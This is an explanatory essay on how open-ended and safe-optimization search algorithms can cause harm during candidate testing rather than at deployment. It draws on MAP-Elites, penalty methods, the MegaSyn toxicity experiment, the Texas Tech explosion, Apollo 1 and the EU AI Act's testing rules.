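# When Testing a Candidate Is Itself the Catastrophe in Open-Ended Search

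## How a search tests its candidates

A search algorithm looks for good solutions among more possibilities than anyone could try one by one. Chemists use them to look for new drugs, engineers to look for cheaper or stronger designs, and software developers to look for better programs. Often nobody can write down a formula that gives a solution's quality in advance, so the algorithm has to try the solution out. Researchers call such problems "black-box". Each solution the search comes up with, such as a molecule or a robot controller, is a candidate. Trying it out is a test (the literature also says "evaluation"), and the resulting number is the candidate's score.

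Most tests are calculations inside a computer and hurt nobody. But testing a drug may eventually require making the compound, testing a robot controller may require letting the robot move, and testing a program requires running code that perhaps nobody has read. A bad candidate can then do damage during the test, before anyone has chosen it for use.

### The loop

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a physical search small enough to follow from start to finish. They joined three motors with washing-machine drain pipe to make a soft robot arm, and they wanted to know how high the tip could reach at each horizontal position. The pipe bends in ways that are hard to simulate, so every test took place on the real arm. A candidate was three numbers, one angle for each joint. The search went round like this:

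1. **Propose.** The algorithm picks a setting that it kept earlier and changes it at random. (At the start it has kept nothing, so the first settings are wholly random.) The result is three numbers in a computer's memory.
2. **Test.** The motors turn to those angles and the arm moves.
3. **Score.** A camera finds a red dot at the tip. The dot's horizontal position determines which of 64 cells the setting belongs to, and its height is the score.
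4. **Keep or discard.** If the cell is empty, or the new setting reaches higher than the one already there, the new setting takes the place. Otherwise the algorithm throws it away.
5. **Propose again**, until the run has used up its 640 tests.

The candidate first acts on the world at step 2. Until then it is only a description, and deleting it does no harm. The algorithm learns nothing about this particular candidate until step 3 and makes its only decision about it at step 4. Discarding a candidate therefore protects anyone who might have used it later, but not the arm, or a person standing next to the arm, during the test. A penalty, which the algorithm subtracts from the score when a test has gone wrong, has the same limitation.

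The algorithm often cannot classify a candidate before testing it. Mouret and Clune point out that a robot's height and weight may be measurable directly, but its energy use can be measured only while it runs. With the soft arm, nobody knew which cell a setting belonged to until the arm had moved.

Simulation changes what step 2 affects, but not the order of the steps. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, notes that researchers mostly evolve robot controllers in simulation first, because real tests are slow and expensive and can damage the robot or its surroundings. Some searches run on real robots from the beginning, so untested controllers act directly on the physical world. When the candidates are programs, there is less difference between a simulated test and a real one, because testing a program usually means running it.

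### One best answer, or many different ones

The loop does not specify how an algorithm proposes candidates or what makes a candidate good. Evolutionary algorithms propose candidates using a method borrowed from biology. They keep a population of candidates, copy the higher-scoring ones with random changes (mutation) or combine parts of two parents (crossover), and let the offspring compete for places in the population. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) observe in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* that a plain evolutionary algorithm does not estimate a candidate's score before testing it. They think this, together with the amount of chance in the proposals, may explain why so few people have used such algorithms where a test can do damage.

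In reinforcement learning, an agent takes one action after another, receives rewards as it goes, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions from what it observes. Lehman contrasts this with evolution, which usually gives a controller a single score for a whole trial. So in reinforcement learning the next action often has to be safe, whereas in evolution the entire trial of a new controller does.

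Either method can serve a search for one optimum. Such a search converges on a fixed goal, and the candidates along the way matter only if they lead there. Open-ended search instead keeps producing new and different candidates.

Novelty search is the plainest case. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the goal from the score altogether and rewarded candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The score of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record:

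ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour among the current population and a permanent archive, and a candidate whose score exceeds a set minimum joins the archive. A "behaviour" might be as simple as where a robot ends up. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot that falls over in all its first attempts. A goal-driven search might reward falling as far forward as possible, which is a dead end. Novelty search rewards falling in a way that no earlier candidate fell, and once the ways of falling run out, the robot has to stay up to do anything new. In their maze and walking tasks, novelty search outperformed goal-driven search. On a physical robot, the method would require the robot to actually fall in all those ways.

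Quality-diversity search looks for candidates that both differ from one another and perform well. The arm experiment used an algorithm of this family, Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites. The user picks a few features and divides their possible values into cells, and the algorithm looks for the best candidate in every cell, such as the fastest robot that is tall and heavy or the fastest that is tall and light. It keeps the best candidate found so far for each cell in an archive, which supplies the parents of new candidates and is also the final result. In a separate experiment with simulated soft robots and a map of 128 by 128 cells, ordinary evolutionary algorithms tested candidates in very few cells, while MAP-Elites covered orders of magnitude more cells with the same number of tests.

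That breadth requires many tests. The arm's map has 64 cells and holds one setting in each, so at least 576 of the 640 tests in a run went to settings that the finished map does not contain. Useless candidates are often ancestors of useful ones, so skipping them could keep the search from finding good solutions. In a third experiment, on neural networks, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four good solutions and found some in distant regions of the map.

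Strictly speaking, MAP-Elites is not fully open-ended, as Mouret and Clune concede: the user fixes the cells at the start and no new kinds of cell ever appear. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a stricter definition, which depends on an observer who tries to predict the system's output. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error about output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if two things hold:

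- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, some still later T′ is harder to predict, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the history helps, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

Random static on a television does not count as novel, because an observer who has learned its statistics has nothing left to learn. The definition concerns predictability, not harm, but it gives some reason to expect that a forecast of which candidates are dangerous will get worse as the search goes on if it is based on a fixed set of past tests. Observing more outputs improves the forecast, but in a hazardous domain that can mean running more tests.

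### Selective discovery

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call this difficulty "selective discovery" and describe it as the problem of "how to find desirable points in the search space without ever evaluating catastrophic ones". Their example is searching for robot controllers without ever trying one that damages the robot. They ask to what extent a search can avoid catastrophic regions and, where it can, what it takes to avoid them with a given level of confidence.

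At the time, they considered open-ended search in the real world too expensive to be practical, and thought that many of the near-term risks lay in moving simulated agents into reality. That view is now out of date, at least for software. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) describe searches in which large language models generate, judge and refine the candidates with little human involvement, and they think such systems are increasingly likely to operate outside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The number of candidates can be very large. Sheth and colleagues say the program-writing system FunSearch took about a million iterations to produce one new method for packing items into bins.

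Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two benchmarks, standard tasks on which researchers could compare methods, but ran neither. The first builds on a system called an Innovation Engine, which Lehman, Risi and Clune describe in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*. In this system, MAP-Elites evolves pictures, and its cells (also called niches) are the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An image-recognition network scores each picture in each niche. The score in the banana niche, for example, is the network's confidence that the picture shows a banana. For the benchmark, the experimenter gives the algorithm lists of wanted and forbidden niches. The algorithm has to reach high scores in every wanted niche without ever discovering a high-scoring picture for a forbidden one.

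This proposal steers the search only by choosing which niches reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that semantic relationships between categories could guide that choice, so that the search avoids categories related to a forbidden one. Lehman and colleagues use a similar control, but to reduce wasted effort. They gave each niche a counter that starts at 10 and drops whenever the niche's offspring fails to improve on anything in the map, and niches with lower counters reproduce less often.

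Mouret and Clune's neural-network experiment gives a rough idea of how well choosing parents would help offspring avoid forbidden results. Most good solutions came from parents nearby in the map, and none of those sampled came from a parent more than halfway across it, but many came from a middling distance. Choosing parents would therefore help without reliably preventing forbidden results. A map of picture categories also has no obvious measure of distance. Since a forbidden picture injures nobody, researchers can freely count failures on the benchmark.

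In the second, simpler benchmark, a novelty search has to discover as many new policies as it can without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. A single crash is a failure, however many new policies the search has found. The novelty score also conflicts with this rule, because it rewards behaviour that no earlier candidate has shown, and the first crash is such a behaviour.

### The safe optimization problem

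Evolutionary computation took up harmful tests between 2009 and 2011 and then mostly dropped the subject, while machine learning has worked on it since 2015. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, set out to bring the two together, and gave a formal definition:

maximize y(x) = f(x) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²) and x ∈ D ⊂ ℝᵈ

subject to y(x) ≥ h

The candidate x is a list of d numbers from an allowed set D. The objective function f gives its true quality, which nobody can observe directly, and each test returns f(x) plus a random measurement error ε. The second line is the safety constraint. Violating it during a test causes an irreversible loss, such as a broken machine or an injured patient. Its left-hand side is the safety function, and h is the safety threshold, a constant known in advance.

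The problem also includes a safety budget and a set of safe seeds. The safety budget is the largest number of unsafe tests the search may make, usually zero or a small whole number. The safe seeds are candidates already known to be safe, which the search uses as starting points. A run ends when it has used up either its safety budget or its ordinary allowance of tests. Kim and colleagues cite a real case with a safety budget of zero, a search for patterns of electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern could set back an animal's recovery.

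This version uses one function as both the objective and the safety function, a simplification that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It suits cases where a bad enough score is itself the harm, but it cannot describe cases where dangerous candidates score well, such as when the fastest robot is also the one that runs people over. The more general form in their 2021 survey separates the objective from the safety functions: maximize f(x), subject to feasibility constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and safety constraints sⱼ(x) ≥ hⱼ.

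Suppose the soft arm were instead stiff and brittle, so that hitting the table would snap it. The objective would still be the height of the tip. The safety function could be the smallest gap between the arm and the table during the movement, with a threshold of two centimetres. A raised posture that an engineer has already checked could serve as a safe seed. The safety budget would be zero if the laboratory had only one arm, but the laboratory might set it at two if it had two spares.

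Measurement error matters more here than in ordinary optimization because the constraint applies to the measured value. At the noise level in Kim and colleagues' experiments, σ = 0.1, a candidate whose true value is 0.1 above the threshold h would measure below h in about 16% of tests and count as unsafe. The survey also notes that an unsafe test may wreck the thing being measured, in which case the experimenter learns only that the candidate fell below the threshold, not by how much.

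Safety constraints and feasibility constraints are both written as inequalities, but they differ in what happens when a search violates them. A feasibility constraint states what a solution needs to be of practical use, such as being physically possible, staying within the range of the instruments, or meeting the design requirements. For example, Mouret and Clune let each motor move only between −150 and +150 steps. A search can violate a feasibility constraint any number of times, because an infeasible candidate breaks nothing and only gets a reduced score or none. Where a mathematical model exists, the algorithm can also predict the violation. Each violation of a safety constraint uses up budget, and one violation beyond the budget ends the run. These violations are also harder to predict, because the safety function is typically a black box too.

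Feasibility and safety are independent. A molecule that costs too much to manufacture is infeasible, but it may be safe to make in the laboratory. A cheap molecule that meets every requirement is feasible, but it is unsafe if it explodes during synthesis. The distinction also affects how to judge an algorithm. Kim and colleagues would sometimes prefer one that finds a worse solution after fewer unsafe tests.

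Their definition assumes a single objective and a fixed space of numbers, and an open-ended search may have neither. The missing objective is easier to handle, because the survey already allows for other goals, such as reducing uncertainty, and a novelty score or a count of filled cells could replace f. The safety constraint would stay the same, since it concerns what happens during the test rather than the goal of the search. The lack of a fixed space is a bigger problem. If candidates are lists of numbers, one can measure how far an untested candidate lies from a safe seed and hope that close neighbours behave alike. Lehman warns that a random mutation of a safe controller may well be unsafe, and that in some robotics tasks most mutations make the behaviour worse, possibly enough to cause damage. In programs, changing one character can turn a command that empties a folder into one that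 empties the disk.

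## Telling harm done by a test from harm done by deployment

Suppose a company wants a program that frees space on its computers. A search generates candidate programs, runs each one and scores it by the number of gigabytes it frees. One candidate deletes temporary files, while another deletes everything it finds and earns the best score. If the company runs its tests on the server where staff keep their documents, the documents disappear before the search has computed that score. If it uses a throwaway copy of the disk instead, the candidate earns the same score and nobody loses a file. Installing that candidate on every computer would be a disaster either way, but someone can still prevent this by reading the program before it is installed.

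This example is invented, but real tests differ in the same way, so anyone who runs or approves a search must first find out what its tests do.

### What to list before the first test

The list should have one entry for each test procedure. Nobody can list the candidates of an open-ended search in advance, but such a search usually has only a handful of procedures, which it repeats many times. Each entry should answer four questions:

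1. What does the test physically do? The answer should cover everything that has to happen to produce a score, including making and preparing a sample.
2. What can it reach? For a robot, that means anyone within range of its arm. For a program, it means every disk and network that the program has permission to use.
3. Can anyone undo the effect? A backup undoes a deletion, but nothing undoes the loss of a finger.
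4. Does the harm come before or after somebody reads the score? If it comes after, there is time to step in, provided the score gives some sign of trouble. A program that waits a week before deleting anything can look harmless tonight.

If a test can affect very little outside itself, we can rule it out as the source of a catastrophe even when the candidates are unpredictable. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, among open-ended systems. It kept finding policies that surprised experts and beat people who had studied its earlier ones. But each policy was tested by playing Go inside a computer, where even the strangest policy could only place stones on a simulated board.

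### Adding up the harm

The total harm of a search is then

total harm = Σ H(x, t) + D(x*)

H(x, t) is the harm from testing candidate x with procedure t. The sum runs over every test in the search, so a candidate that goes through two different tests appears in it twice. D(x*) is the harm from using x*, the candidate chosen for deployment.

Nobody knows these values before the search, so a planner has to estimate them. Suppose, for illustration, that one setting in 200 would crack Mouret and Clune's drain-pipe robot arm. If somebody repairs it each time, 640 tests would crack it about three times on average.

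The safety budget of Kim and colleagues is a special case that counts all unsafe tests equally and caps their number. Their definition has no term for harm from deployment.

The formula is crude because it assumes that cracked pipes and injured people can be measured in the same unit. It also assumes that harms simply add up, but a test that wrecks the only arm prevents all later tests. Its main use is to check for missing terms.

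A review before deployment can change only the last term, D(x*), because the tests are already over. The reviewers may pick a safer candidate, or reduce D(x*) to zero by deploying nothing. This limit holds even where D(x*) is by far the larger part of the total, as it may well be for a product with millions of users.

The formula also has no term for how dangerous a candidate is in itself, because test harm depends on both the candidate and the test. A molecule that is harmless to score with a computer model may be dangerous for a chemist to make. The procedure t includes the quantity, the equipment and the people in the room. So we can only judge whether a candidate is safe to test for a specific procedure, and a good record under one procedure may be weak evidence of safety under another.

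### Molecules computed and molecules made

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, has a program called MegaSyn that invents molecules. It normally rewards predicted activity against a disease and penalises predicted toxicity. For a security conference in Switzerland, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors looked at what would happen if the program rewarded toxicity instead. According to their 2022 article, reproduced in Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the program generated 40,000 molecules within the desired scoring range in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules with higher predicted toxicity than the known ones.

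Every test in this search was a calculation, and nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a search, but not whether the new molecules are actually toxic. VX, which was among the candidates, is known to be toxic, and a few milligrams can kill a person. So testing the candidates did almost no harm, but deploying at least some of them would be lethal.

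The calculation carried a small risk of harm because it left a file behind. Someone could copy its list of 40,000 possible poisons, and deleting the list would not delete the knowledge of how to produce it again. Any harm would come after the scoring, so people had time to limit it. According to Ekins, the journal's editor and reviewers cut more details from the article after its authors had already censored it. Ekins now recommends weighing benefits against risks before such work starts, even though all of it happens on a computer.

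Making a molecule is a different test. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal stresses how much expertise it takes to synthesise a toxic compound and handle it safely, especially a new one whose properties nobody has studied. That difficulty offers some protection against misuse, but it also puts legitimate laboratories at risk, because chemists know least about a new compound when they first make it.

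An accident at Texas Tech University shows what can go wrong at that stage. The US Department of Homeland Security was funding chemists there to work on detecting explosives, which included making new explosive compounds and measuring their properties. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes how two graduate students spent about a month making one such compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. A single batch was too small for all the measurements, and the students worried that the batches might differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once.

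The professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only by word of mouth, and none of the students the investigators interviewed knew of it as a strict limit. The new batch was roughly a hundred times that amount, though nobody weighed it. On 7 January 2010 the senior student put about half of the batch into a mortar, wetted it with a solvent and broke up the clumps. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back without them to stir the compound once more, and it exploded. He lost three fingers, and the blast burned his hands and face and injured one of his eyes.

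The instruments had not yet measured anything from this batch. The planned measurements needed only a few milligrams for heating and 15 to 20 milligrams for each drop of a test hammer, so 10 grams would have been enough for at least 500 drops. A definition of "the test" that covered only these measurements would have excluded the accident, which happened while the student was preparing the sample solely so that he could measure it.

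The students had some evidence that the work was safe. Smaller amounts of the wetted compound had not ignited or exploded on impact, and the students assumed that a larger amount would behave the same way. In the formula, they assumed that H(x, t), which was low when t used a small quantity, would stay low when t used a much larger one.

Nobody had to approve that change. The project's contracts required advance approval for experiments on people and animals and for work with recombinant DNA, but not for work with explosives. The university's chemical safety plan focused on poisoning and other effects of exposure and largely left out explosions.

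### A spacecraft test on the ground

On 27 January 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died when fire broke out in the cabin of their Apollo spacecraft on a launch pad in Florida. They were taking part in a simulated launch on an unfuelled rocket, in which engineers would disconnect the outside cables and check that everything still worked.

The test differed from the planned flight in ways that made a fire worse. The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, whereas in space the pressure would have been about 5. Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a copy of NASA's chronology, reports that investigators found Velcro, foam and other cabin materials burned about twice as fast at the higher pressure. The test had also brought extra fuel into the cabin, including nylon sleeves, plastic bags, paper checklists and two foam pads meant to protect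 equipment during an escape drill planned for the end of the test. No flammability rules covered such items, because they were not flight equipment. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut.

The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* calls the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and states that the organisations in charge had failed to recognise this. According to a NASA investigating panel, the contractor's safety office read outlines of all planned tests and listed the hazardous ones. The safety offices of NASA and the Air Force test range reviewed the list and the outlines, but examined and approved in detail only the procedures on the list. The criteria for listing a test were incomplete, and this test was not on the list. As a result, no fire or medical crew was standing by, and the trained escape team was due to arrive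 only after the test, for a drill.

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) gives two reasons for the oversight. NASA officials believed they had removed everything that could start a fire, and a long series of successful tests in pure oxygen had made them overconfident. Time's *Blind Spot* quotes a related explanation from J. Leland Atwood, president of the company that built the spacecraft. Atwood had thought of testing on the pad as "almost mundane and routine", since there was no fuel aboard and nobody was about to launch. In other words, Atwood had looked for the dangers of the flight, most of which were absent during the test.

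It is less clear that a "hazardous" label would have saved the crew. Even under ideal conditions, opening the hatches took at least 40 seconds from inside and 70 from outside, and the panel doubted that any emergency preparation could have prevented injuries in a fire that spread so fast. To save the crew, the label would have had to lead to a different test, with less flammable material in the cabin or without a crew. A test without a crew was possible. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a copy of a NASA history, reports that engineers later recreated the conditions with nobody in the capsule and that the fire developed almost exactly as it had on the pad.

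The spacecraft might also have been dangerous in use. The Review Board found poor wiring and leaks of a combustible coolant and warned that such defects would put later Apollo operations at risk if they continued.

### The four combinations

A candidate can be harmful or harmless to test, and harmful or harmless to deploy. The real cases cover all four combinations, and the invented disk-cleaning program falls into two of them.

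| | Deployment does little harm | Deployment does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Test does little harm** | AlphaGo's policies, which played simulated games of Go | The toxic molecules, which a computer model scored and nobody made; the disk-cleaning program on a throwaway copy |
| **Test does serious harm** | The Texas Tech explosive, which blew up before the planned measurements | The Apollo 1 spacecraft, with a crew in high-pressure oxygen; the disk-cleaning program on the staff server |

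How to classify the Texas Tech explosive depends on what counts as deployment. It would do harm as a weapon, but the project's only purpose was to learn its properties in order to detect such substances. A reviewer who asked only about that intended use would have found little to object to.

The disk-cleaning program appears twice in the table because changing the test moves a candidate to a different row. A safer test doesn't make deployment less harmful, so the program stays in the right-hand column and still needs a review before anyone installs it.

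### Where European law draws the line

Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as of the end of July 2026, shows the limit of this exemption: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

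So the Act recognises that a test can do harm before anything reaches the market. But whether a test is exempt depends on where it takes place, which is only a rough guide to what it can reach. A search that tries out untested AI agents on the developer's own servers would probably count as exempt research, even if an agent could get from them into other people's systems.

Article 2(8) still requires exempt researchers to comply with applicable Union law, and a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, adds recognised ethical and professional standards. The same recital mentions a separate exclusion for AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That may cover an AI system that designs molecules in a laboratory. The molecules are not AI systems, so any protection for the chemist who makes them has to come from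 other rules.

Article 60 of the AI Act sets separate rules for tests in the real world. These rules previously applied to the high-risk uses in one annex of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, extended them to high-risk AI in certain products with their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. Developers may test both kinds of system in real-world conditions at any time before they go on the market, but they have to follow a real-world testing plan. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, the rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

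For a further group of products, the new provision in AI Act Explorer's *Article 60a* lets a member state allow real-world tests if it adopts a framework for them. The purpose of the tests must be to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, which suits a nearly finished product. A developer who wanted to try thousands of strange candidates on public roads, just to see what they do, would find it hard to claim that purpose.

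Developers can also test under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox", a legal arrangement with a public authority that need not involve an isolated computer. The developer and the authority agree on a plan beforehand, and since the amendment it must include the plan for any real-world tests. Every member state must have at least one such sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. In an open-ended search, the plan could state what each test does, what it can reach and when it must stop, although it could not name the candidates.

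### Trials with real users

Suppose a company gives a new medical chatbot to 500 patients for a month. The patients rely on it as they would on a finished product, so the trial looks like deployment. But the company runs the trial to obtain a score and will withdraw the chatbot if the score is bad, so it also looks like a test. (First-in-human drug trials have the same double character.)

The total harm is the same whether the company counts the patients' risk under H or under D, as long as it counts the risk once. But the company can easily miss the risk altogether, because the developers may assume that the review before release will deal with it, while the reviewers may regard a small trial as part of development.

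The choice does affect when anyone reviews the risk. If the company regards the trial as a test and holds its only review before the general release, the 500 patients will have taken the risk before that review. It is safer to require approval before the trial starts, whatever the company calls it. The AI Act takes a similar approach for the systems that Article 60 covers. Legally, the trial comes before the product is on the market, but the research exemption does not apply. Another recital in the AI Act Explorer describes the rules for such tests as a "specific regime".

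The distinction is harder to draw for systems that keep searching while in use. A heating controller, for example, might try out new settings in its customers' homes every winter. Each new setting is both in use and on trial, so the controller never arrives at a final x*, and the sum of test harms keeps growing for as long as it runs. A review at launch can examine only the settings that exist on that day. To cover later ones, the reviewers would have to approve how the controller chooses and tests new settings, including limits that apply to every setting, such as a minimum temperature in the house.

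## Why penalties come too late

A company could try to enforce a minimum temperature in its customers' homes with penalties. Whenever a heating setting lets a house get too cold, the search lowers that setting's score and tries similar settings less often. But the search can apply this penalty only after someone has sat in a cold house. Penalties are popular because they turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which an ordinary search algorithm can handle. *Constraint handling techniques for metaheuristics* (Lagaros, Kournoutos and colleagues, 2023) describes them as the oldest and still the most widely used technique for handling constraints.

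### Where the constraint enters the algorithm

Almost every penalty method follows the same five steps as the soft-arm search, with a penalty added:

1. x ← a new proposal, based on the record of earlier tests
2. f, v ← the results of testing x
3. score ← f − w · v
4. keep or discard x, depending on its score
5. adjust w and go back to line 1

Here f is the candidate's measured quality, v is the amount by which the test violated the constraint (zero if it didn't), and the weight w is the number of points deducted per unit of violation. v first appears at line 2, after the test has done its harm. Penalty methods differ only in what they do with v afterwards.

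*Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (Coello Coello, 2002) surveys how evolutionary algorithms handle constraints. Many of its formulas are for minimization and add the penalty, so maximization requires subtracting it.

A static penalty keeps its weights for the whole run. In one version, the user sorts violations into levels, from slight to severe, and sets a weight R for each level:

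score(x) = f(x) − Σ Rₖ,ᵢ · vᵢ(x)²

where vᵢ(x) is the violation of constraint i and k is the level it falls into. The algorithm uses the violation at line 3, first to find the right level and then to compute the penalty.

Dynamic penalties also act at line 3, but they grow as the search goes on. Joines and Houck's formula is

score(x) = f(x) − (C · t)^α · Σ vᵢ(x)^β

where t is the number of the current generation. With two of the values they used, C = 0.5 and α = 2, the weight is 0.25 in the first generation and 2,500 in the hundredth. So the penalty is mildest at the start, when the search knows least about where the dangerous candidates are.

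An adaptive penalty changes its weight at line 5, in response to the results. Bean and Hadj-Alouane's method checks the best candidate from each of the last few generations. If all of them satisfied the constraints, it divides the weight by a constant β₁. If all of them violated the constraints, it multiplies the weight by another constant β₂. Otherwise, it leaves the weight alone. The penalty therefore becomes milder after a run without violations, and the weight rises only after several generations of violations.

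The death penalty is the harshest and simplest rule. At line 4, the algorithm throws out any candidate that violated a constraint, or gives it a score of zero, however small the violation. Then it proposes new candidates until one complies.

Deb introduced feasibility-first ranking in 2000. It uses no weight, which Lagaros and colleagues regard as its main advantage. The algorithm compares candidates in pairs at line 4. A candidate that satisfies the constraints beats one that violates them. If both satisfy them, the one with the better objective value wins, and if both violate them, the one with the smaller violation wins. The comparison requires v for both candidates, so the algorithm must have tested both.

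In reinforcement learning the candidate is a policy, and the test is a batch of episodes in which the agent follows that policy. Unsafe moments incur a cost. The constraint says that the expected total cost of an episode, J_c(π), must not exceed a limit d. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, give the standard formulation, in which the algorithm looks for a policy π that maximizes

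L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

J(π) is the expected reward, and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, plays the part of the penalty weight. The algorithm adjusts it after each batch:

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + α · (J_c(πₜ₋₁) − d)

where α is a step size. The subscript t − 1 on the right-hand side means that the multiplier for the current policy depends on what the previous policy did. Written out over the whole run, λ is its starting value plus a running total of past violations, which is why Zhang and colleagues find that it reacts slowly and tends to overshoot. The cost first appears at line 2, when the agent acts, and changes the multiplier at line 5.

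### A trace with three proposals

Suppose a candidate's score is the number x, and testing it does harm whenever x is above 5. The search has no access to this threshold. It proposes 4.2, then 4.8, then 5.5. The violation is the excess over 5, which is 0.5 for the last candidate.

| Proposal | Result of the test | Score with w = 10 | Score with w = 1,000 | Score with infinite w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
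| 4.2 | No harm | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 4.8 | No harm | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 5.5 | Harm | 0.5 | −494.5 | Minus infinity (discarded) |

The third test takes place in every column and does the same harm. Only the number that the search writes down afterwards is different.

The algorithm chooses its nth proposal, xₙ, from the record of the first n − 1 tests, perhaps with the help of random numbers. If only a test of xₙ can reveal v(xₙ), that value is not in the record. The algorithm therefore cannot compute the penalty on xₙ, w · v(xₙ), before the test, so the penalty cannot prevent the test, whatever the value of w.

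The penalty weight cannot delay or prevent the first harmful test. Before that test, every violation is zero, so every penalty is zero too. If two runs use the same random numbers but different weights, they have identical records up to that point, propose the same candidates, and make the same first harmful test at the same step. Changing the weight over time does not help, because it still multiplies zero. The death penalty has nothing to discard yet, and feasibility-first ranking compares the candidates by their objective values alone. All these methods therefore fail at the same step for a laboratory with a safety budget of zero.

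The penalty weight matters after the first violation, but less than one might expect. In the trace, any weight above 2.6 ranks 5.5 last, so a search that selects parents by rank will continue the same way whether the weight is 10 or 1,000.

With a low weight such as w = 1.2, the harmful candidate scores 4.9, the best of the three, and the search will probably use it as a parent. A weight this low follows the "minimum penalty rule" that Coello Coello describes, which is to keep the penalty as low as possible, just above the level at which a violating candidate would be the overall optimum. In this example that level is 1. The rule exists because the best permitted solution often lies on the boundary, and a severe penalty makes the search less likely to approach it from the forbidden side. This makes sense when bridges collapse only in a simulation, but when the tests use real bridges, the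 rule keeps the search testing dangerous designs.

### Penalties that start before the limit

Every penalty so far, except the Lagrangian one, is zero until a candidate breaks the constraint. Coello Coello calls these exterior penalties and contrasts them with interior ones, which start small and grow towards infinity as a candidate approaches the boundary from the permitted side. Suppose the search in the trace subtracts 0.2/(5 − x) from each score. Then 4.2 scores 3.95 and 4.8 scores 3.8, so the search now prefers 4.2 and may never propose 5.5.

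Because of this advantage, the argument about identical first accidents does not cover interior penalties. Lagrangian penalties can have a similar effect if the tests measure costs that are still below the limit. But an interior penalty needs a safe candidate to start from, and Coello Coello says this is the main reason evolutionary algorithms seldom use interior penalties. It also needs safe tests to show how close they came to doing harm, which the small batches of explosive at Texas Tech did not show the students.

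Even with a good warning, one large random change can take the search from 4.2 to 5.5. Only testing 5.5 would reveal that the search had crossed the boundary.

### When it is enough to learn from harm

Penalties do reduce later harm. Once the search has tested 5.5 and given it a bad score, it will propose fewer candidates nearby. If the harm is a cracked drain pipe that somebody can replace in ten minutes, a few cracks may be acceptable as a way to learn which positions to avoid. This reasoning fails if the first accident can kill someone or destroy the only prototype.

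Some methods use an accident for more than lowering a score. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, store the unsafe situations an agent encounters. From time to time, they make mutated copies of its policy, using the stored situations to scale the mutations so that the copies try different actions in similar places. In simulated navigation tasks, the method earned about as much reward as a learner that ignored safety, and its safety violations were comparable to those of constrained methods. But it needs unsafe situations to learn from, and the researchers assume that the agent can collect them in a simulator.

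Allmendinger and Knowles (2011), in *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments*, studied searches in which testing a bad candidate can destroy the hardware it runs on. They imagine a laboratory developing a robotic capsule for patients to swallow. The laboratory has a fixed number of prototypes and can send new control software to each by radio. Bad software may destroy the capsule that runs it, and the laboratory cannot replace lost capsules. Every loss reduces the number of programs the laboratory can test in each generation.

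Their experiments used artificial problems in place of capsules. Each candidate was a string of 50 bits. They could vary how many other bits influenced each bit's effect, with more influences making a problem more "rugged", and how far a few bits dominated the rest. At the start of each run, they generated 1,000 random candidates and took the best 30 as the population. They set the lethal threshold at the score of the 250th best, so about three quarters of the random candidates would have been lethal. Each run lasted up to 200 generations, and they averaged the results over 100 runs.

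The published pseudocode evaluates a new candidate before comparing its score with the threshold. If the score is too low, the algorithm applies a death penalty by keeping the candidate out of the population, and it also permanently removes one of the population's places to account for the lost hardware.

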